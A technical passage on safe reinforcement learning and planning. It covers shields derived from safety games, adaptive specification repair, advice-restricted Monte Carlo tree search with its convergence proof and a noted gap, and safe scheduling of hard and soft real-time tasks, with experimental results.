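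*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) gives the general rule for shields, including those for systems whose state is partly hidden. If the model has exactly the same possible transitions as the real system, a shield computed from the model is valid for the real system, whatever the probabilities. For avoiding bad states, it is enough that the model contains every real transition, even if it also contains extra ones. If all the outcomes in the model stay in the winning region, so do the real ones, which are among them. If the model may be missing real transitions, the same hard guarantee is generally impossible. Guaranteeing that the system reaches a goal requires the exact set of transitions, because a plan may otherwise rely on an outcome that exists only in the model.

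A cautious modeler will include doubtful outcomes in the game, as long as enough safe actions remain. One observation is enough to prove that an outcome is possible, but no amount of data can rule an outcome out.

Brorholt and colleagues assume that the possible transitions are known and learn only their probabilities, which they consider much more realistic than assuming a complete model. They estimate each probability as an interval that excludes zero, so a possible transition is never ruled out, however much data they collect. They need these estimates because their shields allow a limited risk; a shield that allowed no risk would need only the list of possible transitions.

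### When assumptions fail during operation

Some departures from the model are foreseeable but too rare to treat as normal. One approach adds them to the game as "disturbance edges". When the controller chooses an edge, the token may occasionally follow a disturbance edge instead. *Optimally Resilient Strategies in Pushdown Safety Games* (2019) defines this formally. *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (2017) credits Dallal, Neider and Tabuada with the idea and with an algorithm for safety games.

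The aim is to grade the winning states by how many disturbances they can withstand. A state withstands none if a single disturbance can take the system out of the winning region, or if the opponent can force the system into such a state. Repeating the calculation gives the states that withstand one disturbance, two, and so on, and the controller prefers actions that keep this number high. Suppose a strong wind could push the robot from the base onto the ramp. Modeling the wind as an ordinary outcome of the long way would leave no winning states, whereas modeling it as a disturbance leaves the winning region unchanged and shows that the base withstands no disturbances. Although these disturbances are called "unmodeled", someone has to list their edges in advance.

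*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall et al., 2025) presents RepairRL, a system that handles violations of its assumptions about the environment even when nobody listed them in advance. RepairRL keeps these assumptions as logical formulas, separate from the guarantees that the controller must provide. A monitor checks events against the assumptions. When the monitor detects a violation, the system pauses the agent and weakens the assumptions until they fit the observed events. If no controller can then provide all the guarantees, the system weakens some of those too. Finally, it computes a new shield.

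One test case is a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high and must stop when there is methane, because of the risk of explosion. The first model assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two rules contradict each other and the old shield has no defined behavior. The repair applies the first rule only when there is no methane.

Georgescu and colleagues trained agents under the original assumption and tested them in conditions where it fails. An agent with a fixed shield for both rules complied fully in training but never in the test. With the adaptive shield, the agent complied in every test, and its average reward was −765, compared with −747 for the fixed shield. A controller that followed one fixed strategy computed from the repaired rules also complied, but scored −1,018. The agent with the adaptive shield scored higher because it could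 optimize among the allowed actions.

In the model of the video game Seaquest, a submarine's oxygen fell by one unit per step, but in the test the oxygen fell twice as fast below a certain level. The shields built on the wrong rate failed in almost every test run, while the adaptive shield kept the submarine supplied with oxygen in all of them.

These results measure compliance with the repaired guarantees, which can be weaker than the original ones. In the mine, for example, the repaired guarantees allow the water to stay high for as long as there is methane. The method also needs a finite-state description of the system, and the search for a repair can be slow when the specification is large. Its most serious limitation is that it reacts only after a violation. If the robot discovers the ramp by landing on it, a repaired model will correctly forbid the short cut from then on, but the robot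 is already in the attractor and has no safe action left.

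## Restricting the tree search to safe actions

### Advice as a condition on paths

Solving a safety game identifies the safe actions, while a tree search looks for the most rewarding ones. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues connect the two through advice, a logical formula that can be checked on any path of H steps from the current state. Chakraborty sets out the same framework in more detail. Examples of such formulas are "no state on the path is bad", "the robot visits the charger at least once", and any pattern that a regular expression can describe.

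The formula applies to whole paths, but a tree search picks one action at a time, so the framework translates the formula into conditions on single moves. After a path shorter than H, the advice allows an action if at least one outcome of that action has a continuation that satisfies the formula. It allows a chance outcome if some continuation from there satisfies the formula.

### Why "avoid bad states" is not enforceable

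With a horizon of three steps, ten paths start at the robot's base. Only one contains a fall: short cut, ramp, edge, fallen. The other nine satisfy the advice "avoid bad states", and four of them also begin with the short cut.

However, no strategy permits all four of these paths and excludes the fall. In one of them, the robot takes the short cut, lands on the ramp, moves to the edge and gets back to the base. The robot makes the same choices on the path that ends in a fall. The two paths differ only in the last chance outcome, which the robot does not control.

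Advice is enforceable if the controller can follow it whatever chance does. The 2020 paper calls this "strongly enforceable". Formally, advice is enforceable from a state s₀ for a horizon H if there is a strategy σ such that

- the paths of length H that follow σ from s₀ are exactly those that satisfy the advice, and
- σ allows at least one action after every shorter path that follows σ.

Busatto-Gaston and colleagues prove that enforceable advice admits either all outcomes of an action or none. "Avoid bad states" fails this test at the edge, where it admits the return to the base but rules out the fall. Their example is Pac-Man, where the player must avoid ghosts in a maze. The advice "avoid ghosts" admits a path on which Pac-Man goes left and a nearby ghost happens to turn upwards, although going left could also have lost him the game.

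Advice that is not enforceable may still have an enforceable part, meaning enforceable advice whose paths all satisfy the original formula. The union of several such parts is also enforceable, because the controller can combine the strategies that enforce them, so there is a largest enforceable part if any exist. If none exists, the controller cannot enforce the advice from its current state. This happens in Pac-Man, where several ghosts can trap the player.

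For a safety requirement, the largest enforceable part consists of the paths that follow the safety game's most general strategy for a horizon of H steps. When the robot is at the base with three steps to go, five of the ten paths remain, and all five begin with the long way.

The construction also works for goals, because advice concerns paths of a fixed length, which gives every goal a deadline. The safety game is then played on the tree of possible futures, and its bad positions are the ends of paths that violate the formula.

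### The pruned tree

The search works on a tree whose nodes are the paths of up to H steps from the current state. Pruning this tree by some advice deletes every action and outcome that the advice does not allow, leaving exactly the paths that satisfy the advice. If the pruning removes only some outcomes of an action, the probabilities of the others no longer add up to 1, so the planner has to scale them up.

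This rescaling is why enforceability matters. Suppose a planner pruned the robot's tree using "avoid bad states" directly as advice. The short cut would survive, because one safe continuation is enough to keep it. At the edge, only the return to the base would remain, now with probability 1. The short cut would then be worth 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5 over three steps, against 9 for the long way. The planner would take the short cut however large the penalty D for a fall, because the pruned tree would no longer include the fall.

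Enforceable advice removes whole actions from the search tree without changing the outcome probabilities of the actions that remain. Any strategy that uses only the remaining actions therefore has the same expected reward in the pruned tree as in the full tree.

### The UCT rule with fewer actions

Selection advice restricts the choices inside the search tree, and it has to be enforceable. At a node p, the search picks the action with the highest UCT score from σ(p), the set of actions the advice allows there, instead of from all actions. Next states still come from the original probabilities.

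At the base with H = 3, the search never tries the short cut as a first move. It spends all its iterations on what follows the long way, where both actions are available in the second and third steps. With D = 100, pruning also narrows the range of the total reward over three steps from [−95, 10] to [6, 9]. Since C has to suit the scale of the rewards, a planner with advice can use a much smaller C and explore less.

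### Restricting the root or the whole tree

Restricting the actions at the root of the search tree is enough to protect the robot. The controller executes only the first action of each plan, which is one of the actions the search tried at the root. If all of these are in the most general strategy of the safety game, the executed action is safe, regardless of which actions the search tries deeper in the tree.

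Restricting the search only at the root can make its value estimates misleading. Suppose the robot has to choose between two depots, both safe to enter. From the north depot, a steep path earns 10 on average, after deducting the penalty for occasional falls, and a safe flat path earns 1. From the south depot, there is a single safe road, which earns 3. A search restricted only at the root values the north depot at 10 and sends the robot there. At the next step, the steep path is a root action, so the advice rules it out and the robot earns only 1. A search restricted throughout the tree values the north depot at 1 and the south depot at 3, so the robot goes south.

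Restricting the actions at the root makes the next action safe, and restricting them below the root keeps rewards that the planner will not be allowed to collect out of its value estimates. Restricting below the root takes more computation, because the planner must find the allowed actions at every node it visits instead of once per decision. For this reason, Chakraborty restricts only the root in the thesis's Pac-Man experiments.

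Even when the restriction applies throughout the tree, the estimated reward can differ from the actual reward if the advice covers only the next H steps. With H = 3, the robot's best plan in the pruned tree is to take the long way twice and then the short cut, for a total of 9. But the robot plans again after each step, always three steps ahead, so the short cut is forbidden whenever it would be the next action, and the robot earns only 6 in three steps. The estimate is also 6 if the planner uses the winning region W at every depth and allows an action only if all its outcomes lie in W.

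### Simulation advice

Simulation advice limits which random continuations count towards the first estimate of a new node's value. It does not have to be enforceable, so "avoid bad states" can be used unchanged.

The simplest method is to simulate paths as usual, discarding each one that violates the advice, until one satisfies it. Chakraborty shows that the probability of producing a given acceptable path is its original probability divided by the total probability of all acceptable paths. If no path satisfies the advice, the estimate is 0, the lowest possible value once rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

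Discarding whole paths filters random outcomes as well as the controller's choices, because it removes simulations that go wrong through bad luck along with those that go wrong through a bad decision. For the robot with D = 100, the average results of a simulation are as follows.

| Simulation | From the base, three steps left | From the edge, one step left |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 5.2 | −50 |
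| Random actions, falls thrown out | 7.8 | 0 |
| Random safe actions, chance unfiltered | 7.25 | No safe action |
| Best possible value | 9 | −50 |

At the edge, the filtered estimate is badly wrong because half of all moves from there end in a fall and the filtered simulations include none of these falls. At the base, it is closer to the best possible value than the unfiltered estimate is. Random play takes risks that a sensible controller would avoid, so ordinary simulations make a safe state look worse than it is. Simulation advice corrects this error but can make a risky state look better than it is. Choosing only safe actions, without filtering the random outcomes, avoids the second error, but the planner then needs the solution of the game during simulations too.

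Simulation advice without selection advice does not ensure that the executed action is safe, and it can delay the discovery of danger. The first time the ramp comes up after the short cut, the search adds a node for the ramp and runs a simulation from it, which contains no fall. The second time, it adds a node for the edge, and the simulation again contains no fall. From the third time on, the search draws the outcome at the edge with the true probabilities. The first fall therefore shows up after 40 trials of the short cut on average, compared with 20 in an ordinary search.

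The distortion fades as a node gets more visits, because the search simulates from each node only once, when it creates it. After n visits, the estimate from that simulation makes up 1/n of the node's average. Selection advice also removes the worst cases, since a node at the edge with a step left never enters the pruned tree. In the Pac-Man experiments, using both kinds of advice won more games than using either alone.

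### The convergence theorem

Plain UCT comes with a guarantee for long searches, and Busatto-Gaston and colleagues set out to show that advice preserves it. Their theorem concerns a single search from a state s₀ with horizon H. The selection advice must be enforceable and must satisfy what they call the optimality assumption: at least one strategy with the highest expected total reward in the full tree follows the advice. The simulation advice can be anything. Then, after n iterations,

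- the expected value at the root differs from the highest expected total reward by an amount of order (ln n)/n, and
- the probability that the action with the best average at the root is not optimal tends to zero.

The proof has five steps.

1. It treats the simulation as a black box that returns a random number between 0 and 1, with a fixed distribution for each node. Simulation advice changes the distribution and nothing else.
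2. It treats each node as a row of slot machines, one per action. The payouts of a machine drift, because the search below it is still changing its mind. The proof needs two properties, the "drift conditions": the average payout of each action settles down in expectation, and the total of n payouts rarely strays from its expected value by much more than √n.
3. It establishes these conditions from the bottom of the tree upwards. One step above the horizon, the payouts of an action are independent and have a fixed distribution, so a standard inequality for sums of independent variables is enough. Further up, the proof uses results of Kocsis and Szepesvári, who showed how the conditions at one level carry over to the next. This gives the guarantee for a search without selection advice and with any simulation method.
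4. A search with selection advice behaves exactly like an ordinary search on the pruned tree. The pruned tree is itself an MDP with the original probabilities, since enforceable advice does not touch chance. The search therefore converges to the highest expected reward in the pruned tree.
5. By the optimality assumption, an optimal strategy of the full tree survives the pruning. The two trees then have the same highest value, and any action that is optimal at the root of the pruned tree is optimal in the full tree too.

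The third step extends the original result slightly. Kocsis and Szepesvári analyzed a version of UCT that builds its tree to full depth in every iteration, while most programs add one node per iteration and estimate the rest by simulation.

### When the optimal strategy is unsafe

Whether the optimality assumption holds depends on the rewards. In the robot example with H = 3, the short cut is worth 9.5 − 0.05D in the full tree and the long way is worth 9. If D is at least 10, the long way is optimal and the advice allows all its later moves, so the theorem applies. If D is below 10, the assumption fails because the only optimal strategy begins with the short cut, which the advice removes.

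In the second case the first four steps of the proof are unaffected. The search still converges, but to the best value in the pruned tree. With D = 4, it settles on the long way and a value of 9, although the short cut is worth 9.3. (A remark in the 2020 paper equates the values of the two trees for all enforceable advice. This example contradicts it, and the lemma that follows the remark correctly adds the assumption.)

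Busatto-Gaston and colleagues point out that a designer can make the assumption true by setting a large enough penalty for reaching a bad state. The penalty must be larger when the danger is rarer. If the short cut ended on the ramp once in a thousand trips instead of once in ten, it would be worth 9.995 − 0.0005D, and D would have to be at least 1,990.

A penalty may not be enough when the advice uses the winning region at every depth. The best plan in the full tree can then include a dangerous action whose consequences would come only after the horizon. For example, the robot can take the short cut in its third step because the plan ends before it could fall. That plan is worth 9, while the best plan in the pruned tree is worth 6, so the assumption fails for every D. Terminal rewards can fix this by lowering the value of plans that end in a dangerous place. For the robot, terminal rewards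 of −30 on the ramp and −10 at the edge are enough if D is at least 16.

If safety is a hard constraint, however, the assumption does not need to hold. The pruned tree, like the safe part of the MDP, keeps every strategy with zero risk over the period the advice covers, so its highest value is the right target. The difference between this value and the unrestricted optimum is due to the safety requirement. For the robot with D = 4, the difference is 0.3 over three steps.

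If the advice uses the winning region, the pruned tree is the tree of futures of the safe part of the MDP, so the result on long horizons applies to that part under the same condition as for any other MDP. Planning with a large enough H then comes as close as desired to the best long-run average reward of any safe strategy.

### A gap in the proof

The third step of the proof relies on the analysis of UCT that Shah and colleagues criticized. They objected to how it treats the rate at which the payouts at a node concentrate around their expected value. The drift conditions require an exponential bound on deviations from that value. Under such a bound, if a deviation of z√n has probability at most q, a deviation twice as large has probability at most q⁴. Kocsis and Szepesvári derived this bound for the inner nodes of the tree from a lemma that requires independence, which is missing at those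 nodes.

The problem seems to go beyond presentation. Shah and colleagues cite earlier work by Audibert and others showing that the rule behind UCT concentrates only polynomially, even for a single row of ordinary slot machines. A polynomial bound is much weaker than an exponential one, because doubling the deviation only divides the probability by a fixed factor, such as 16. Concentration is this weak because the best action can have a run of bad luck at the start, which is not exponentially unlikely. The logarithmic bonus then grows so slowly that the search may ignore this action for a very long time. Cömer, Blüml and colleagues (2025) state in *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* that the exponential bound holds only in the lowest layer of the tree.

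The theorem on advice appears to have the same gap. Both the 2020 paper and the thesis extend the drift conditions from each level of the tree to the one above by using a bound of Kocsis and Szepesvári that has the disputed exponential form. The (ln n)/n rate therefore lacks a valid proof for trees with more than one layer of decisions, and so does the claim about wrong choices, which depends on the same conditions.

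The steps that deal with advice are sound, because they say nothing about the bonus. They show that a search with enforceable advice is an ordinary search on a smaller tree, so any correct theorem about ordinary search can take the place of the disputed one. The known repair is to use a bonus that grows faster:

value(p, a) + C · count(p)^{1/4} / √count(p, a)

After 10,000 visits to a node, the fourth root is 10 and the square root of the logarithm is about 3, so this rule returns to rarely tried actions more often. Shah and colleagues proved that, under this rule, the error of the expected value at the root shrinks at best in proportion to 1/√n, apart from any error in the values used at the horizon. At n = 10,000, 1/√n is 0.01 and (ln n)/n is about 0.0009, ignoring constant factors, which can be large in both cases.

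Shah and colleagues' first proof assumed that actions have deterministic outcomes, so it would not apply to the robot. Dam, Maillard and Kaufmann (2024), in *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, prove a rate of the same order for random outcomes, and note that Shah and colleagues cover this case in an appendix to the journal version of their paper. Cömer and colleagues also allow random outcomes, as long as the probabilities stay fixed. Pruning the tree with enforceable advice keeps them fixed, but pruning it with "avoid bad states" would change them, and the search would converge to the value of the wrong model.

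The repair has some drawbacks. The proofs assume that one action is strictly better than the rest, and the constants in the bonus depend on the depth of the node. Cömer and colleagues add that choosing these constants correctly requires an estimate of the gap between the best and second-best actions. The analysis by Dam and colleagues also covers a search in which every iteration goes through the tree to full depth. Simulations from newly added nodes, and therefore simulation advice, would need a further argument, although each node contributes only one simulation estimate.

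Nobody seems to have found a valid proof for the logarithmic bonus so far. Kong and Indelman (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning*, still describe it as an obstacle to guarantees for a finite number of simulations and use the polynomial bonus instead. Even a valid proof might guarantee little in practice. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (2014) constructs a tree of depth D in which the number of iterations UCT needs to settle on the best branch is a tower of D − 1 exponentials.

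None of this affects safety, because the game guarantees that the executed action is safe even after a single iteration, with either bonus and any values of the constants. The gap leaves uncertain how soon the search finds the most rewarding safe action and, with the original bonus, whether it finds that action at all.

### The same strategy as a shield

A shield applies the most general strategy to an agent that learns by trial and error. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues proposed a general framework for this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). Busatto-Gaston and colleagues write that the method analyzes the full state space of the game in advance and computes the set of unsafe actions. They add that such a shield could serve directly as selection advice for a tree search.

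The safety argument is the same in both cases, since it does not depend on how the agent chooses among the allowed actions. A shield can offer the agent only safe actions, or it can replace the agent's choice when that choice is unsafe. The second design needs a rule for choosing the replacement. Cano Córdoba, who extends shields to systems with delayed observations, picks the safe action that scores best on a measure such as robustness. A planner with advice needs no such rule, because it proposes only allowed actions and ranks them by estimated reward.

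A shield acts when the agent executes an action, so it resembles a restriction at the root. The agent's estimates reflect the shield only after it has trained with it. In the two-depot example, an agent that trains with the shield finds the steep path blocked whenever it visits the north depot, learns that the depot's value is 1, and goes south. An agent that gets the shield only after training still estimates the north depot's value at 10, so it keeps going there and getting 1 until further training corrects the estimate. A planner does not learn from one decision to the next in this way, so its search has to include the restriction from the start.

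A planner also uses less of the game's solution than a learning agent does, because it needs the allowed actions only at the nodes of its current tree. A learning agent may explore the whole system during training, so its shield must cover every state it could reach. The planner can look up the allowed actions in a solution computed beforehand, if the game is small enough to solve, or work them out for the next few steps while it plans.

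## Advice computed before planning: scheduling with hard deadlines

A scheduler decides which of several waiting jobs a processor works on next. Some jobs, such as a brake command in a car, must never be late, while others, such as a screen update, may be late with a penalty. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues used this problem to test advice from a safety game on systems with up to about 10³⁰ states. They computed the advice once, before planning started, so the tree search only had to look up which actions the advice allowed.

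### Hard and soft tasks

A task system has one processor and several tasks, each of which releases an endless series of jobs. Time passes in ticks. Three things describe a task:

- the possible running times of its jobs, with their probabilities;
- its deadline, counted in ticks from a job's arrival;
- the possible times between one arrival and the next, with their probabilities.

No job's running time exceeds its deadline, and a task's next job never arrives before its current one is due, so each task has at most one job waiting. The scheduler may interrupt a job and resume it later. A job's running time is unknown until the job finishes.

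The scheduler must finish every job of a hard task on time. Each late job of a soft task incurs a fixed cost, and the scheduler must keep the average cost per tick as low as possible without missing a hard deadline.

Geeraerts, Guha and Raskin introduced this scheduling problem for known probabilities in *Safe and Optimal Scheduling for Hard and Soft Tasks* (2018). They modeled it as a finite MDP and solved it with Storm, a program that analyzes probabilistic models. They also proved that it can be solved in exponential time and that it is PP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as deciding whether a randomized computation succeeds for more than half of the possible outcomes of its coin tosses.

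### The scheduler against the task generator

For each task, a state records the time left until the deadline, a distribution over the remaining running time and a distribution over the time until the next arrival. For example, if a soft job that takes one or two ticks has run for one tick without finishing, its remaining running time becomes one tick with probability 1.

In each tick, the scheduler gives the processor to a waiting job or leaves it idle. Its opponent, the task generator, then chooses for each task whether to do nothing, let the current job finish, submit a new job, or replace an unfinished soft job with a new one, which incurs the cost. Missing a hard deadline puts the system in the only bad state, which it never leaves.

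Take the small scheduling example described earlier, in which the hard job needs one tick and both jobs are due after two.

| First tick goes to | Hard job before the second tick | Allowed in the second tick |
|---|---|---|
| Hard job | Finished | Soft job or idling |
| Soft job | Still needs one tick | Hard job only |
| Nobody | Still needs one tick | Hard job only |

All three choices in the first tick are safe, because the hard job can still run in the second. The most general strategy restricts the scheduler's choices only when the hard job must run immediately to meet its deadline.

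This game can leave out soft tasks, because a soft job affects the hard ones only by occupying the processor for a tick, which to them is the same as an idle tick. The game is therefore much smaller than the MDP. For systems too large for Storm, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues estimate the number of states as the product of (c + 1)(a + 1) over all tasks, where c is a task's longest running time and a is its longest time between arrivals. Their largest system has 4 hard tasks, 12 soft tasks and about 10³⁰ states. If all 16 tasks contributed equally to this number, the hard tasks alone would have about 3 × 10⁷ states.

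### Solving the game without listing its states

The number of states still grows exponentially with the number of hard tasks. According to Chakraborty, the study computed the most general strategy with AbsSynthe, a solver that handles whole sets of states as formulas. *AbsSynthe* (Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues, 2014) describes how the solver works.

The solver takes a Boolean circuit as input. The circuit's memory bits, called latches, hold the state. The controller sets some of the circuit's inputs, and the environment sets the rest. A formula for each latch gives its next value, and one latch records whether an error has occurred. A circuit with 50 latches can have 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) states, even if it contains only a few hundred logic gates.

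AbsSynthe represents a set of states by a formula that is true in exactly those states. It stores the formula as a binary decision diagram, a graph that tests one bit after another and merges identical parts. In the circuit with 50 latches, the set of states with the error latch on has 2⁴⁹ members, but its diagram tests only one bit.

The solver then grows the attractor from the bad states. In each round it adds the states from which the environment can force the next state into the current set S:

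UPRE(S) = { q : for some u and every c, δ(q, u, c) is in S }

Here u is the environment's input, c is the controller's input and δ(q, u, c) is the next state. To compute this set, the solver takes the formula for S, replaces every latch with the formula for its next value, and eliminates the inputs. The environment moves first in each round, unlike in the delivery robot's game. An encoding of the scheduling problem must therefore keep the scheduler from seeing how the generator will respond to its choice. For instance, the encoding can store the scheduler's choice in latches and let the generator respond at the start of the next round.

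Two urgent hard jobs show what a single round can do. Let d₁ be on if job 1 still needs one tick and is due at the end of the current one, and let d₂ be the same for job 2. The controller's bit r gives the tick to job 1 if it is on and to job 2 if it is off. The next value of the error latch e is

e or (d₁ and not r) or (d₂ and r)

The controller cannot avoid an error if this formula is true for both values of r. With r on, it becomes "e or d₂", and with r off, "e or d₁". Both are true exactly when

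e or (d₁ and d₂)

is true. The solver has now found every state in which both jobs need the same tick, whatever the rest of the system is doing. With 50 latches, this one short formula adds 2⁴⁷ states to the attractor, about 1.4 × 10¹⁴.

When the set stops growing, one more substitution gives the most general strategy as a formula over states and actions. The planner can evaluate this formula at any node of its search tree.

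None of this helps in the worst case, because the graph can be exponentially larger than the circuit that describes it. Brenguier and colleagues note that the problem for circuits is complete for EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Therefore, no algorithm can solve all such games in polynomial time. The decision diagrams can also become exponentially large. In practice, the 2014 version handled several tens of latches and a few hundred gates.

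AbsSynthe can also simplify a game by merging states into groups. When it is unclear which state in a group the system occupies, the solver assumes whichever is best for the environment. If the controller wins this coarser game, it wins the real one too. If the solver can't establish a win for either player, it takes another latch into account and tries again. Advice from a coarse game would be safe but could forbid some safe actions. On most of the benchmarks that Brenguier and colleagues tried, the method performed best without merging, though a few games could be solved only with merging.

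### Earliest deadline first

Advice can also come from a classical scheduling rule called earliest deadline first, which takes much less computation. While any hard jobs are waiting, the scheduler runs the one with the nearest deadline. In the remaining ticks, the planner can choose to run a soft job or idle.

Earliest deadline first requires no computation in advance, and it meets all hard deadlines whenever any scheduler could. Suppose a schedule meets them all, but in some tick it does not run the waiting hard job with the nearest deadline. That job must run in a later tick, before its deadline. If the two ticks are swapped, the urgent job runs earlier, and any hard job it displaces still runs in time because its deadline is at least as late. Repeating such swaps turns the schedule into earliest deadline first without causing a miss.

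The argument holds from every state in the winning region, so a planner that follows the game's advice can switch to earliest deadline first at any time. It also gives another test for safe actions. An action is safe if and only if earliest deadline first would meet every hard deadline afterwards, whatever the task generator does.

*Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems* (2026) uses a related check for a learned scheduler that distributes neural-network jobs over several chips. At run time, a "safety envelope" certifies the beginning of each proposed schedule and can replace it with a reference schedule. An experiment with the envelope switched off was only diagnostic, because hard deadlines are not guaranteed without it.

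Earliest deadline first restricts the scheduler more than the hard deadlines require. Suppose a hard job and a soft job arrive together every three ticks and each takes one tick. The hard job is due after three ticks, the soft job after one, and a late soft job incurs a penalty of 10. Earliest deadline first always runs the hard job first, so every soft job is late and the average penalty is 3.33 per tick. The most general strategy also allows the soft job to go first, so the penalty can fall to zero.

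Earliest deadline first is enforceable, but this example shows that the pruned tree may contain no optimal schedule, in which case the convergence theorem's optimality assumption fails. In their slides, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues call the rule "too restrictive" but say it is easy to calculate and can be applied to larger systems.

In other scheduling problems, a formula can give the safe choices directly. *Real-Time Hard Peak Age-of-Information Safety with No-Regret Learning* (2026) studies a scheduler that must keep the age of its data within a hard limit. It derives a linear inequality that the choice in each time slot must satisfy, and combines it with online learning. The scheduler never misses a deadline in the model, and its total loss against a benchmark chosen in hindsight grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of slots. Both results assume that a safe choice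 exists in each slot. In a safety game, staying in the winning region ensures this.

### Learning the probabilities without a hard miss

Busatto-Gaston and colleagues assume that the scheduler knows all deadlines and all possible running and arrival times, but not how likely each time is. This is enough to solve the safety game. The scheduler can then use only safe actions while it collects data to estimate the probabilities, which the planner needs to minimize the cost of late soft jobs.

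For a distribution with r possible values, they want every estimated probability to be within ε of the true one, with probability at least 1 − γ. This number of independent samples is enough:

r · ⌈ (ln 2r − ln γ) / (2ε²) ⌉

The half-brackets mean rounding up. For a soft task with two possible running times, ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.05, the formula gives 2 × 877 = 1,754 samples. The bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent samples is likely to be from its expected value. It is larger than necessary because the factor r counts separate samples for each value. Every sample helps to estimate all the probabilities, so 877 would be enough.

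The lemma also assumes that every true probability is larger than ε. An estimate within ε of the truth then cannot be zero, so the learned model has the same possible outcomes as the real system.

Collecting the samples is harder than working out how many are needed. A job must run to completion to give a valid sample of its running time. Safe scheduling provides these samples for every hard task, but it may never leave enough time for some soft jobs to finish. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues give two sufficient conditions for safe learning.

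A system is "good for sampling" if the safe part of its MDP contains, for each soft task, a state in which a new job of that task arrives and the scheduler can guarantee to finish it on time without risking a hard deadline. The learning algorithm takes random safe actions until it reaches such a state, runs the job to completion and starts again. It keeps reaching these states with probability 1, because every state in the safe part has a path back to the initial state, in which all tasks have just released a job. Such a path exists because each task's past arrivals can be repeated until all the patterns end in the same tick. However, it can take exponentially long to reach a suitable state.

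"Good for efficient sampling" is a stronger condition that rules out such waits. For each soft task, there must be states from which the scheduler can finish all future jobs of that task as well as all hard jobs. From anywhere in the safe part, it must be able to reach one of these states within K steps, where K is polynomial in the size of the task system. The whole learning process then takes at most

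T + |F| · (T + K)

steps. |F| is the number of soft tasks, and T is a bound on the time needed to collect enough samples for one soft task, or for all the hard tasks together.

The following system meets only the weaker condition. A hard job arrives every four ticks, takes two ticks and is due two ticks after it arrives, so it must run as soon as it arrives. A soft job arrives every three ticks, takes one or two ticks and is also due two ticks after it arrives.

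| Arrival of the soft job | Free ticks before its deadline | Can it finish? |
|---|---|---|
| Tick 0 | 0 | Never |
| Tick 3 | 1 | Only if it takes one tick |
| Tick 6 | 2 | Always |
| Tick 9 | 1 | Only if it takes one tick |

The pattern repeats every 12 ticks. The job that arrives at tick 6 always finishes, so the system is good for sampling. It is not good for efficient sampling, because one soft job in four arrives with a hard job that needs both ticks.

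Guaranteed completion keeps the samples unbiased. In Chakraborty's version of the example, a soft job takes one tick with probability 0.4. If the scheduler ran soft jobs in all the free ticks and counted every one that finished, it would record an average of 1.2 short jobs and 0.6 long ones every 12 ticks, and so estimate the probability of a short job at two thirds instead of 0.4. Counting only the jobs that arrive at ticks 6, 18, 30 and so on gives the right answer.

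Learning need not be slow when a system fails the stronger condition. This system yields one valid sample every 12 ticks, so 1,754 samples take about 21,000 ticks. A scheduler can sometimes learn even when the weaker condition fails. In the small example with a hard and a soft job due after two ticks, the hard job always needs one of those ticks, so a long soft job can never finish. The scheduler could still learn the probabilities, because a soft job that has not finished after one tick must be long.

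The theoretical guarantee of a near-optimal schedule requires far more data than the experiments needed to find an optimal one. In the earlier example of an MDP with 1,000 states, the bound on lost reward allowed an error of only 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ in each probability. By the sample formula, that accuracy requires almost 3 × 10¹⁴ samples for a distribution with two values. But when Chakraborty tested a system with one hard and three soft tasks, data from a few hundred ticks were enough to find a schedule that was optimal in the real system. With fewer data, some learned models lacked outcomes that the real system could produce, so it is safer to build the game from the outcomes known in advance.

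### Costs with and without advice

Storm computed exact optima for systems with three or four tasks but ran out of time on larger ones. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues therefore used tree search and compared it with deep Q-learning. Q-learning estimates the long-run value of every action in every state from experience. Deep Q-learning stores these estimates in a neural network instead of a table.

For each decision, the tree search looked 30 ticks ahead and explored 500 nodes, using 100 random simulations to estimate the value of each. A full tree of that depth has about 2³⁰ states, or roughly a billion. The Q-learning agent trained for 10,000 steps, using a network with two hidden layers of 64 units each. Each method had three variants. The first allowed all actions but set a very high penalty for missing a hard deadline. The second restricted actions to those allowed by the game's most general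 strategy, and the third to those allowed by earliest deadline first. These two strategies served as advice for the tree search and as a shield for the learning agent.

The table shows the average cost per tick over 600 ticks. H stands for hard tasks and S for soft tasks. "Missed" means the scheduler missed a hard deadline, and a dash means the exact optimum is unknown or the variant does not apply. In the system marked "fixed", the times between arrivals are not random.

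| Tasks | States | Optimum | Search, penalty | Deep Q, penalty | Search, game | Deep Q, game | Search, earliest deadline | Deep Q, earliest deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4S | 10⁵ | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.56 | – | – | – | – |
| 5S | 10⁶ | – | 0 | 0.13 | – | – | – | – |
| 10S | 10¹⁸ | – | 0 | 0.96 | – | – | – | – |
| 1H, 2S (fixed) | 10² | 0 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1H, 2S | 10⁴ | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
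| 1H, 3S | 10⁵ | 0.28 | 1.13 | missed | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| 2H, 1S | 10⁴ | 0 | 0.92 | missed | 0 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2H, 5S | 10¹⁰ | – | 3.44 | missed | 1.93 | 2.39 | 2.14 | 2.48 |
| 3H, 6S | 10¹⁴ | – | 4.17 | missed | 2.88 | 3.42 | 2.97 | 3.47 |
| 2H, 10S | 10²² | – | 0.3 | missed | 0.03 | 1.42 | 0.03 | 1.6 |
| 4H, 12S | 10³⁰ | – | 2.1 | missed | 1.2 | 2.68 | 1.3 | 2.87 |

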